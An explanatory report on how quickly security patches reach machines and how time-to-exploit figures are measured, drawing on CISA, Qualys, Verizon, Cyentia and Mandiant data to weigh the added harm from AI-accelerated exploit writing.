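# Patch adoption curves and the real-world impact of AI-accelerated exploitation

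## From a software flaw to a patched machine

When a software maker learns of a security flaw, it writes a fix, called a patch, and offers it to users. Some machines install the patch the same day, others weeks later, and some never do. An attacker who works out how to use the flaw can harm only the machines without the patch. AI models can now turn a published patch into a working attack within hours. How much harm does that speed add, given that a slower attacker would also have found many machines unpatched?

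### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Public ones get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists vendors, open-source projects, bug-bounty firms and research groups among the organizations that can issue these numbers. The issuer can reserve a number well before it publishes the record that describes the flaw. Researchers often use the record's publication date as the disclosure date because it is easy to look up, and some of the figures below depend on that choice.

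A patch is the update that removes the flaw. An exploit is code or input that uses the vulnerability to do something the machine's owner forbids. A proof of concept triggers the vulnerability without giving the attacker control, and often only crashes the program. But usage varies. CISA describes a proof of concept as code that would allow exploitation, and many researchers write "proof-of-concept exploit" for either thing, so comparing success rates across studies requires checking how each study uses the term.

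A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before its public disclosure. An n-day has already been disclosed or fixed, and attackers exploit it on machines that lack the fix. *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities* (Lidestri and Rowe, 2022) uses "zero-day" more broadly, for any vulnerability that remains unpatched, which would include many flaws the public has known about for months.

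CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of real attacks, and owners have a clear action to take, usually installing the vendor's update. A failed attack counts as evidence, even one against a honeypot (a decoy machine). Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing a proof of concept do not count.

CISA's KEV catalog had 1,814 entries on December 6, 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, a third-party tracker. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted 359,627 records in the official CVE list in June, so roughly one record in two hundred has a KEV entry. The share of flaws exploited could be higher, because CISA lists only those it can confirm. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 order that set up the catalog, estimated that attackers had used less than 4% of known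 vulnerabilities. On either figure, most flaws are never exploited, and for those the speed of exploit writing has so far made no difference.

### The dates in a flaw's life

Eight dates matter, and different people control the delays between them. The table gives them in their usual order.

| From | To | Delay | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Report to the vendor | Reporting delay | The finder |
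| Report to the vendor | Public fix in the source code | Fixing time | The vendor or the project's maintainers |
| Public fix in the source code | Patch release | Release delay | The vendor, through its release schedule |
| Patch release | Disclosure | Disclosure delay | The vendor and the finder, usually by agreement |
| Disclosure | Public exploit | Exploit development | Researchers and attackers |
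| Public exploit | First exploitation | Attack delay | Attackers |
| First exploitation | Installation | Remaining wait for the patch | The machine's owner, or the vendor where updates install themselves |

The start of the sequence is the hardest part to observe. Lidestri and Rowe could not find a discovery date in any database they used. They could estimate when a flaw was introduced from the release date of the earliest affected version. For 7,893 operating-system vulnerabilities, the median time from that release to disclosure was 1,364 days. At some unknown point in that period, someone found the flaw and decided whether to report it, sell it or keep it.

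Once a vendor receives a report, it usually faces a deadline. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes the standard arrangement, coordinated disclosure, in which the finder goes through an intermediary and the vendor gets a fixed period to prepare a patch before the details are published. The deadline exists because vendors respond to publicity, though publicity also informs attackers. Lidestri and Rowe cite earlier work on 420 vulnerabilities in which vendors took 28 days on average to patch a flaw after its disclosure, compared with 65 days when disclosure was delayed.

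Public exploits and attacks need separate dates. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, distinguishes them in *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*. An exploit is public when somebody has posted enough for others to reproduce it. An attack is established by evidence from a victim's machine, and the attacker may have used code that nobody else has seen. CERT/CC does not assume that either event causes the other. Time to exploit, the most widely quoted measure of attacker speed, runs from disclosure to the first *known* exploitation and is negative for zero-days.

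So the order in the table is only the usual one. CERT/CC works with six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, owners deploy the fix, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and somebody observes attacks. Six events can occur in 720 orders. The vendor must know of a flaw before fixing it, and the fix must exist before anyone deploys it, which leaves 120. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* reduces the number to 70 by assuming that the vendor learns of a flaw immediately after the public does, if not before, and that a public exploit immediately makes the flaw public. The 70 range from orders in which attacks and a public exploit both precede the vendor's first knowledge of the flaw to orders in which every machine has the fix before the public learns of the flaw.

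That good outcome is realistic mainly for software that the vendor runs itself, such as a web service, because the vendor both writes and installs the fix. Owners of other machines decide when to install a patch, and outsiders can only pressure them to do it. In June, CISA (2026) announced a directive for US government agencies, BOD 26-04, which replaced the 2021 order and cited the prospect that AI will narrow the time between patch release and exploitation. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that, for the most serious flaws, agencies must fix the affected system, disable it or take it off the internet within three calendar days.

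The KEV catalog is now one of four factors that set the deadline, along with whether the machine is reachable from the internet, whether an attacker can automate every step, and how much control a successful attack gives. The directive also requires agencies to search for intruders when they patch the worst flaws, because a fix rarely removes someone who is already inside (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). The patch date therefore marks only when a machine stops being vulnerable to new attacks through that flaw.

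### A gap that opens before disclosure

Whether outsiders can see a fix before its release depends on how the vendor works. Microsoft keeps the source code of Windows private, so the patch is normally the first public trace of the correction. An open-source project changes its code in public, often on the hosting site GitHub, and the corrected lines sit there for anyone to read while the project prepares its next release. For a given machine, the patch gap starts at that moment:

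patch gap = (release date − date of public fix) + (installation date − release date)

The second bracket is the deployment lag, the only part an owner can shorten without building the software from source. For closed-source products, the first bracket is normally zero.

Tran and colleagues measured how often projects publish a fix before the CVE record appears. They took the 31,935 records in the official CVE list, as of June 22, 2026, that link to a patch on GitHub, and retrieved the patches for 26,803 of them. In 97.1% of these cases, the project had committed a fix to its public code first. The fix preceded the record by a median of 18 days and a mean of 147, so a minority of fixes were public for a very long time before anyone formally announced the flaw.

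This typically gives an attacker who reads code changes more than two weeks of notice. Defenders benefit less because the change may carry no security label. In addition, 70.2% of the patches came without test files, so even an alert user had no ready-made way to check whether a system was affected.

The 18-day figure should be discounted somewhat, though. The sample is about 7% of all CVE records, and the need for a GitHub patch excludes most closed-source software. A project may also announce a flaw on its own mailing list before the CVE record comes out, in which case part of the measured gap is only a delay in publishing the record. The study timed the fix in the code rather than the release, so an installable release may already exist during the gap. Attackers also have to identify the relevant change among many ordinary ones. Tran and colleagues assume that attackers can monitor repositories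 to do this, which seems fair, but they don't measure how often attackers do it.

Other samples show the same order of events with a smaller margin. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traced 312 vulnerabilities and found that the fix came before disclosure in 85.9% of cases and after it in 6.1%. A fix in this sample can have several dates. For one flaw in the Apache James mail server, the corrected package reached a public software repository on October 19, 2017, the project announced the release late that evening, and the GitHub release followed the next morning.

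Lidestri and Rowe studied operating-system products, including Windows, Android and several versions of Linux, and found that the median patch came one day before disclosure. The middle half of their 8,860 cases ran from 14 days before to 8 days after, and about 36% of patches came after disclosure. They date a patch from the vendor's release, while Tran and colleagues date it from the first change in the code, and large vendors tend to publish the patch and the announcement together. The long head start is best treated as a finding about open-source software. Much commercial software contains open-source parts, however, and its makers have to incorporate the fix and ship their own update before customers can install it.

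### WannaCry, 59 days after the patch

WannaCry was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and it spread by itself between Windows machines in May 2017. Its dates are unusually well documented. The US National Security Agency first discovered the exploit it used, EternalBlue, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *WannaCry*. The agency kept the flaw for its own offensive work, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*, so the delay in reporting it was deliberate.

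Microsoft eventually learned of the flaw and released a patch on March 14, 2017, the same day the flaw was disclosed. Microsoft warned in its support page, *MS17-010* (2017), that the worst of the patched flaws could let an attacker run code on a machine remotely through an old version of the Windows file-sharing service.

On April 14, 31 days after the patch, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. From April 21, researchers were reporting tens of thousands of computers infected with DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same release. WannaCry struck on May 12, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the exploit became public. Attackers didn't need AI or much skill at reading patches, because they could download a finished exploit.

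The attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. *WannaCry (2017)*, from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Estonia, gives a higher count of more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries. The US Treasury's figure, reported in BloombergQuint's *U.S. Sanctions North Korean Hackers For Damaging Online Attacks*, is about the same. These figures count only affected computers, and the number of vulnerable computers was presumably larger. WannaCry stopped locking devices after a security researcher found and activated a kill switch on the first evening.

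In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected another 603 NHS organizations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices. Officials estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost, and five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched in March, although old equipment got much of the blame at the time.

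A minority of machines ran Windows XP, and their owners did not have those 59 days to install a patch. Microsoft no longer supported XP and, as Fortune (2017) reported, released a patch for discontinued systems only late on the day of the attack.

NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had also sent critical alerts in March and April telling organizations to patch. But it could not force a local hospital to act, and the health department had no formal way to check whether organizations had complied. The National Audit Office noted that properly managed firewalls would have protected organizations even if they had not patched, so attackers cannot always reach an unpatched machine.

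The public events in this case happened in a fairly good order. The vendor had a fix before the public knew of the flaw, and the public knew before the exploit came out. CERT/CC scores each of its 70 sequences of events by how well it turns out for defenders, and this one gets 9 out of a possible 12. The score doesn't reflect what went wrong because the model treats deployment of the fix as a single event. CERT/CC acknowledges that "diffusion" would describe deployment better, with each machine in its own state. The harm depends on when each machine is patched, and on May 12, 2017, some Windows machines had been running the patch for 59 days while others had yet to receive it.

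## Patch adoption curves: how fast fixes reach machines

A patch adoption curve, S(t), shows the share of affected machines that still lack a patch t days after a stated starting date. If S(30) is 0.4, 40% of those machines are still unpatched on day 30.

Two numbers summarize the curve. The half-life is the time until owners have patched half of the affected machines. The daily patching rate is the share of the remaining unpatched machines that owners patch each day. Between day a and day b, the average rate is:

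daily patching rate = 1 − (S(b) / S(a))^(1 / (b − a))

If 4% of the remaining vulnerable machines are patched each day, the half-life is 17 days, and at 1% it is 69 days. Real rates fall over time because the machines that are easiest to patch are patched first. A half-life is therefore of little use for estimating how many machines remain vulnerable after three months.

The starting date can change the measured patching time by weeks. Deployment lag begins when the patch is released, but researchers often count from disclosure, from the day CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalog, or from the day a scanner first finds the flaw on a machine.

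### Averages and the machines nobody patches

Security teams commonly report their mean time to remediate, the average number of days they take to fix a flaw. This average leaves out unpatched machines because they have no fix date.

Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* warns that a team can improve its mean time to patch by closing the quick cases and leaving the hard, risky ones alone. Suppose a company has 100 vulnerable machines. It patches 60 on day 5 and 20 on day 30, and it never patches the other 20. The mean over the patched machines is about 11 days. If the company never patched the day‑30 group either, the mean would be 5 days, but 40 machines would stay vulnerable instead of 20.

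Survival analysis avoids the problem. Statisticians use it in medical studies that end while some patients are still alive, and in patching studies an unpatched machine takes the place of a surviving patient. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies together the shares of machines that get through each day without a patch:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here nᵢ is the number of machines under observation and still unpatched at the start of day i, and dᵢ is the number patched that day. If the data on a machine stop at day 40, it counts in n until day 40 and then drops out, so the analyst doesn't have to guess whether anyone patched it later.

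### The records behind Verizon's 2026 report

The largest recent measurement is in Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). Qualys, a US company that sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, analyzed more than one billion records from 2022 to 2025, covering over 10,000 organizations. Each record tracks one "instance", Qualys' term for one KEV-listed flaw on one machine, from detection until the flaw is gone. Verizon, the US telecoms company, used the records in the 2026 edition of its widely cited annual Data Breach Investigations Report.

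In 2025, 85.2% of instances were still open when CISA added the flaw to the catalog. A week later 63.0% were open, after 21.2 days 33.1%, and after 90 days 11.9%. (Qualys's text at one point calls the starting date "disclosure", but its chart counts from the KEV listing.)

For the first three weeks, the formula above gives 1 − (33.1/85.2)^(1/21.2), or about 4.4% a day. From then until day 90, the rate is about 1.5% a day. Owners would patch half of the remaining machines in 15 or 16 days at the early rate, and in about a month and a half at the later rate.

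Patching can slow after three weeks even if no owner loses interest. If owners patched three quarters of their machines at 7% a day and the rest at 1%, and neither rate ever changed, about 37% of all machines would be unpatched after 21 days and 10% after 90, which is close to the curve Qualys found. The slow group would make up more than half of the unpatched machines by day 21 and nearly all of them by day 90. An attacker who arrives late would therefore find mostly slow-group machines, unlike one who arrives in the first week.

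The Qualys curve mostly describes common software because it counts instances, so a flaw on millions of office computers outweighs one in a few thousand routers. It covers only KEV-listed flaws, which owners have the most reason to fix. The organizations in the data pay for vulnerability scanning and presumably patch better than those that don't. Qualys also excluded records that customers had marked as ignored or disabled, some of which may be for machines the owner had decided not to patch.

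Counting from the KEV listing can also make owners look faster than they were, because the patch may have been released some time before the listing. A patch installed ten days after the listing could have been available for far longer.

Qualys concludes that manual patching has reached a limit and that companies need the kind of automated system it sells, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Abbasi (2026), who runs threat research at Qualys, writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that the data is the strongest case the company has made for changing the patching model. The counts are still useful, but they should be considered separately from the sales argument.

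An appendix to the Qualys study gives more data on the curve, using Verizon's reporting years, which run from November to October. The table's opening shares and daily rates are calculated from Qualys's counts and percentages.

| Days since KEV listing | Still open, year to October 2024 | Still open, year to October 2025 | Daily patching rate since the previous row, year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
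| 0 | 80.4% | 85.8% | – |
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% | 3.2% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 3.1% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 0.8% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% | 0.5% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% | 0.2% |

These figures don't match the calendar-year curve well. At three months, 20.6% of instances were open in the appendix and 11.9% in the main study. Qualys says the two may differ slightly because the years start in different months, but nine percentage points is a large difference for a two-month shift, and Qualys gives no other reason. Estimates of harm based on this data would be safer using a range of 12% to 21% for the share open after three months.

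The comparison between years is more consistent. Patching improved until the year ending in October 2024, then got worse at every milestone. Qualys blames the number of instances, which rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year. Owners closed 480.2 million of them, up from 285.1 million, but did not keep up.

The first-week figures complicate that explanation. The share of flaws still open at day 7 rose from 60.0% to 68.1% when counted from the KEV listing, but only from 58.3% to 60.2% when counted from the day a scanner first detected the flaw on the machine. Owners were almost as quick as the year before to patch flaws once they were detected. Much of the early deterioration had other causes. Owners had patched a smaller share before the listing (12.1%, down from 16.6%), and scanners may have found more of the flaws late.

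Qualys also emphasizes the flat end of the latest curve. Between day 280 and day 364, the open share fell by only 0.7 points, compared with 1.3 points the year before. Qualys concludes that owners have effectively stopped working on what remains, but missing follow-up data may explain much of the flattening. Qualys published the appendix in May 2026, so a flaw that CISA listed in October 2025 could not yet have a full year of data.

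The counts fit that explanation. For the year to October 2024, 15.1 million instances were open at day 364, but only 10.7 million were still open when observation ended, so owners kept patching after the first year. For the following year, the counts are 47.3 million and 47.1 million. They would be this close if Qualys ran out of data on many machines before day 364 and counted their flaws as still open. Qualys acknowledges the short follow-up but expects it to make the tail look better than it is. These counts suggest it makes the tail look worse, so the 9% figure is probably too high. The first-month figures are more reliable because nearly every flaw was tracked for that long.

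The share of KEV instances that organizations fix in the first week after detection has barely moved in four years. In a passage that runZero (2026) quotes, Verizon suggests that this share, 30% to 40% for organizations "at their very best", may be an initial measurement of the "speed of light" for patching. But the figure is an average over thousands of organizations and every kind of machine, so it can't show how fast the best of them patch. Cyentia Institute's *Patching, Fast and Slow* plots a separate curve for each organization in its data, and some patch very quickly while others patch very slowly. The stable average seems to describe current practice more than a limit on patching speed.

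### Nine days, 21 days and 43 days

News reports and vendors' blogs quote several figures for how long patching takes, and they seem to contradict each other. They measure different things.

| Figure | What it times | Starting date | Cases it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days (median) | One flaw on one machine | Detection by a scanner | Fixed cases only |
| 21.2 days (mean) | One flaw on one machine | KEV listing | Fixed cases only |
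| About 12 days (half-life) | One flaw on one machine | KEV listing | All cases, fixed or open |
| 43 days (median) | One flaw on every affected machine in an organization | Detection | Flaws that the organization fixed everywhere |

The nine-day median makes patching look fastest. It stayed at nine days in both of the last two reporting years, even as the share of open instances rose, because it excludes unpatched machines. The mean, measured from the same starting point, was 23.6 days because a minority of very slow repairs pulls it up. When Qualys counted from the KEV listing instead, the median for fixed cases in the latest year was 13 days. A half-life that includes the open cases, estimated from the table above, is about 17 days. Excluding unpatched machines therefore lowers the figure by about four days even at the midpoint, where the exclusion matters least.

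The 21.2-day mean comes from the calendar-year study. The mean in the appendix is 36.5 days, another unexplained difference between the two sets of figures. The 12-day half-life in the table is an estimate from the calendar-year curve and includes machines patched before the listing. Among machines still unpatched on the day of the listing, the half-life is about 16 days.

Verizon's 43-day median instead measures how long organizations take to fix a flaw fully, which means patching every affected machine. One forgotten server can keep a flaw from counting as fixed even if all the others are patched. The more than 13,000 organizations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of their KEV-listed flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026). A median over all the flaws would not exist if fewer than half were ever fully fixed,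 so the 43 days must describe only the flaws that organizations finished fixing.

Owners closed about 91% of instances but fully fixed only 26% of flaws. A flaw is fully fixed only when every affected machine is patched. If a flaw affects 14 machines and each has a 91% chance of getting the patch, the chance that all 14 get it is 0.91^14, or about 27%. This example only shows that both percentages can be true. Real machines don't behave independently, because neglected ones tend to sit together in the same department or product line, and large organizations have many more than 14 machines.

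Most of the remaining flaws were partly fixed. According to Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026), a blog post from another security vendor, the share that organizations had not fixed at all rose from 12% to 16%. That leaves 58% partly fixed, up from 50% the year before. An attacker who needs only one way into a network can still use a flaw that the victim has patched on nine machines out of ten.

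The fall from 38% to 26% also overstates the drop in patching work. The median organization had 16 KEV-listed flaws to patch, up from 11. Multiplying each number by that year's percentage gives about four fully fixed flaws in both years. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall percentage, but it is consistent with organizations completing about as many fixes as before while the number of flaws to patch grew.

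The rise from 32 to 43 days is less certain. Verizon's 2025 report, as quoted by ASIS International (2025), gave 32 days as the median for edge devices, the firewalls and remote-access gateways that connect a company's network to the internet. Organizations had fully fixed about 54% of the flaws in those devices. The 2026 report gives 32 days as the previous year's figure for all KEV-listed flaws. Eclypsium (2026), which reproduces the passage, doesn't mention the difference. If Verizon never calculated a separate 2025 figure for all KEV-listed flaws, part of the 11-day rise comes from comparing different equipment. The drop in the share of flaws fully fixed doesn't have this problem, because Fisher (2025), in *Postcards From the Edge*, gives 38% as the 2025 figure for the whole catalog.

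Writers also mix up the statistics. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026) calls the 43 days a mean. The mean would almost certainly be higher, given how much the slowest cases raise the averages in Qualys's data.

AI explains little of this decline. Verizon's data run from November 2024 to October 2025, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this period predates the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. The figures are best read as a baseline for how quickly organizations patched before AI models began finding large numbers of new flaws for them to fix.

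### From managed laptops to hospital equipment

Company computers on a managed update service get patches fastest. One such service, Microsoft's Windows Autopatch, sends each monthly update to successive groups of devices, called rings. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a 2026 paper by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, uses Autopatch's schedule as an example of fast patching. According to the paper, Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices, and it forces a restart on day 11.

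A device may not install a patch as soon as it is offered, and most Windows patches take effect only after a restart. The rings also make the first week less protective than "90% in seven days" suggests. MMS MOA's *Windows Autopatch and Hotpatch*, a set of conference slides, shows rings holding 1%, 9% and 90% of devices, with the largest ring last. In such a fleet, about nine machines in ten may not receive the patch until the end of the week. S(t) would then stay near 90% for several days before falling steeply, so an average daily rate would describe it poorly.

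Customers can change the schedule, and Microsoft's documents give different versions of it. In one set of Microsoft presets, the last two rings get the update after nine and ten days and then have five and three days to restart, so the forced restart falls on day 14 and day 13, respectively. Microsoft's *Windows quality update end user experience* gives a nine-day wait in its text but a seven-day wait in its timeline. In its example of a laptop whose owner is on vacation for the first two weeks, the laptop comes back online on day 14, gets two days' grace and must restart on day 16. Day 11 is therefore the fast end of a range, even for fleets with automatic patching.

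Other office computers also get fixes fairly quickly. Qualys looked separately at 52 KEV-listed flaws with complete attack timelines, a selection that leans toward well-known cases. The median time to fix a flaw on desktops and laptops was consistently under 14 days, even when a single flaw produced more than 12 million records.

Servers take longer to patch. The median was 125 days for a flaw in WebLogic, which runs business applications, and 116 days for one in Veeam's backup software. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a common framework for building Java applications, the median was 49 days and the mean 266. Some owners fixed it within weeks, while others took a year or more to find and replace every copy.

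Cisco IOS XE, the operating system of many routers and switches, shows a different pattern. The median repair time for one flaw was 232 days and the mean was 263, even though attackers had begun to exploit it 30 days before its disclosure. The median and mean are so close that a large group of fast owners can't have masked much slower repairs by the rest. Older figures from Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, are similar, with a half-life of 36 days for flaws on Microsoft systems and 369 days for those on network devices.

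Owners don't neglect all network equipment, however. In Verizon's 2025 data, organizations fully fixed 53% of KEV-listed flaws in edge devices, compared with only 38% overall, as Fisher reports. Edge devices face the internet and owners know that attackers target them, so owners may prioritize them even when they are awkward to patch. Still, nearly one in three of these edge-device flaws remained fully unpatched, according to GreyNoise (2025).

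Weighting can hide products that are patched slowly. Tenable, another vendor that supplied data to Verizon, sorted KEV-listed flaws by product type. In its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), the average share of machines without the fix was above 50% in nearly every category, with development tools worst. Qualys's curve had fallen to about 35% after four weeks. These figures would be compatible if Tenable gave each flaw or category equal weight, because a few very common programs that owners patch quickly dominate Qualys's total. Tenable doesn't explain its averaging in enough detail to confirm this.

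There is no comparable curve for industrial controllers or medical devices. Qualys's breakdown covers desktops, edge devices and infrastructure such as servers and network equipment. Xiao and colleagues place industrial, medical and internet of things devices among the systems that n-day attacks have historically harmed most, because they are slow or difficult to patch, but they give no half-life. It is reasonable to assume that these machines wait at least as long as routers for fixes, but any estimate of harm to hospitals or factories depends on that assumption.

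### Why installation takes so long

Some of the delay is deliberate. A bad patch can stop a business just as an attack can, so companies try updates on a few machines before installing them everywhere. Autopatch's rings exist for this reason. Many companies also allow changes to important systems only during set maintenance periods, and a patch that misses one has to wait for the next.

Downtime is harder to avoid. An employee can restart a laptop over lunch to finish installing a patch, but restarting a router cuts off everyone who depends on it, and a factory controller may have to run for months without stopping. Companies surveyed for the Ponemon Institute's *Costs and Consequences of Gaps in Vulnerability Response* (2020) named being unable to take critical systems offline as a cause of slow patching, along with a lack of resources and having no shared inventory of their systems.

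Missing inventories can make it unclear which team owns a server, and patching tools don't help if no team believes it does. Divided responsibility also slows patching, because the security team usually finds the flaw but another team runs the machine and has to approve the work. In the Ponemon survey, 88% of respondents said they had to coordinate with other teams to patch, which added an average of 12 days. That is longer than the nine-day median for an entire repair in Qualys's data, but the Ponemon survey is older and relies on respondents' own estimates, so the 12 days are only a rough guide.

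Owners of some equipment can't install fixes themselves. If only the manufacturer can change a device's firmware (its built-in software), a hospital or factory has to wait for the manufacturer, even if a patch for the underlying component has been public for months. In Cyentia's data, flaws also stayed open much longer on versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported than on newer versions.

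Staff time limits how fast organizations can patch, but Cyentia found little difference in speed between small, medium and large ones, probably because large organizations have more machines to patch as well as more staff. Priorities matter too, but severity scores appear to have surprisingly little effect on them. Flaws with the lowest scores on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10, disappeared fastest, and those rated 10 were among the slowest. This may be because severe flaws are more common in systems that are hard to patch. Organizations did fix flaws with known exploits faster than the rest, and the difference was largest at big companies.

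Faster attacks would affect these causes differently. A company that expects an attack within hours can cut its testing short and accept the risk of a broken update, but it can't rewrite a manufacturer's firmware or patch a server it doesn't know about. Faster attacks are therefore likely to speed up patching more in the early part of the curve than in the tail.

### What has changed since 2015

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015), the classic study of patch adoption, tracked 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs, including Chrome, Firefox, Word and Adobe Reader, on 8.4 million machines over five years. The data came from users of Symantec's security products who had agreed to share it. The researchers looked at the program files on each machine, so they could see software that a network scan would miss.

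A survival analysis found that the median time for a patch to reach half of the vulnerable machines was 45 days. The median was 24 days for software developers' machines and 18 for security analysts'. Chrome, which updated itself in every version studied, was the only program whose patches reached 90% of vulnerable machines for more than 90% of its vulnerability groups.

They also found that a patched machine can become vulnerable again. One computer might hold several copies of the same program, or several programs that contain the same faulty component, each with its own updater. An owner could patch one copy and leave another in place, or later install an old version along with a printer driver. For 80 vulnerabilities in code that two programs shared, the two programs' patches came out up to 118 days apart, with a median gap of 11 days. Survival analysis normally treats patching as final,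 so a curve that follows only one copy of the software will make the machine look safer than it is.

Nappa and colleagues also compared when machines were patched with when exploits appeared. The median share of machines already patched when an exploit appeared was at most 14%. For all but one of the exploits they detected in real attacks, more than half of the machines were still vulnerable at that point. An attacker with an exploit on the first day would therefore typically have found only slightly more vulnerable machines than the actual attackers did, but would have had more days to attack them.

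Later studies of businesses found a wide range of half-lives. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, written with the vendor Kenna Security, covered nearly 300 organizations and reported a median of 100 days, with a quarter of vulnerabilities open for more than a year. *Patching, Fast and Slow*, which draws on later volumes of the same series, reports a half-life of about one month, with 16% of vulnerabilities still open after a year.

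Empirical Security gives a half-life of 159 days and a mean of 183, which it attributes to the second volume and a sample of more than 500 firms. But according to Cyentia Institute's description of the series, the third volume says that the second took its repair times from only 12 firms. The 159-day figure may therefore rest on much less evidence than the larger sample suggests. The studies also cover different mixes of machines, so the drop from 159 days to about 30 isn't a trend.

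All of the Cyentia figures include vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited, many of which companies can reasonably fix later. According to Telecompetitor, an earlier Verizon report found that half of critical vulnerabilities were fixed within 55 days of a patch becoming available.

Owners now fix exploited flaws on business computers fairly quickly. The half-lives estimated from Qualys's four yearly curves are roughly 20, 17, 12 and 17 days after the KEV listing. Over the same years, the mean time from detection to repair fell from 79.5 to 23.6 days, counting only the instances that owners fixed. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Nappa's 45 days, which covered ordinary flaws, included home users and ran from the start of patching. But automatic updates, which made Chrome an exception in 2015, are now common on desktops and laptops, and the longest delays in the recent data are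 on servers and network equipment.

In May 2026, Microsoft's Autopatch began using hotpatches by default on eligible devices to remove the wait for a restart. Hotpatches take effect as soon as the device installs them. *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Tulip, 2026) reports that four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each patched 90% of them in half the time it previously took. Tulip works at Microsoft, which presumably chose the four companies, so their results may be better than most customers can expect. Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch is enabling hotpatch updates by default* (2026) reports an average time saving of three to five days.

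Hotpatched devices still need a restart every January, April, July and October. The June 2026 update also required one, as Microsoft announced in *Hotpatch-enabled devices will restart after installing the June 2026 Windows update* (2026), with the next restart-free update due in August. In the first three months of the new default, only the May update took effect without a restart.

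## Time to exploit: what the figures measure

The harm from slow patching depends on when attackers start exploiting the flaw. Time to exploit is supposed to measure this, but published figures for 2025 include −7 days, 0 days, 44 days and 120 days. They differ because analysts start and stop the count on different dates and assign flaws to years differently.

### Three intervals under one name

The interval from disclosure to the first attack is the one most directly related to harm, and it is the hardest to measure. Attackers don't announce their attacks, and evidence of the first one may surface long afterward.

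Many analysts instead measure the time from disclosure to public exploit code, because a posting on a site like GitHub carries a date. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarizes a 2020 study by Householder and colleagues, who found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities. The median delay was 2 days, but some code took far longer to appear, which raised the mean to 91 days. Tenable found public proofs of concept for 1,665 of 63,862 vulnerabilities, and 56% of these proofs of concept appeared within seven days.

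Published exploit code often leads to no known attack. Mandiant, a Google-owned incident-response company, knew of no exploitation for 72% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 that had a public proof of concept or exploit, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

A third interval ends when a catalog such as CISA's KEV lists the flaw. Listing dates are easy to look up, but they include the time it takes somebody to notice the attacks, confirm them and add the entry. CISA publishes the date it adds a flaw and leaves out the date of first exploitation, as Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, complains. (Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that records the two dates separately.)

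Suppose a vendor discloses a flaw on March 1. A researcher posts exploit code on March 3, attackers first use the flaw on March 20, and a catalog lists it on May 10. The "time to exploit" is 2, 19 or 70 days, depending on which of these events the analyst measures to.

### How Google's average fell below zero

The most quoted series comes from Google and Mandiant. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives a mean time to exploit of 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports a mean of −1 day for 2024. Mandiant's own annual report, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), estimates −7 days for 2025.

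Google counts from the patch's release rather than from disclosure. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), a Mandiant study of 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019, found that patches came out about nine days after disclosure on average, although 59% came out the same day. If that gap still held in 2025, Google's figure of −7 days would be about +2 when counted from disclosure.

A negative mean also doesn't require most attacks to come early. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, eight of them ten days after the patch and the other two 75 days before it:

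mean = (8 × 10 − 2 × 75) / 10 = −7 days

For eight of the ten flaws, owners had ten days to patch, so the median time to exploit is +10 days. If investigators later trace the two early campaigns back another 30 days, the mean drops to −13 days, even though no attacker has become faster.

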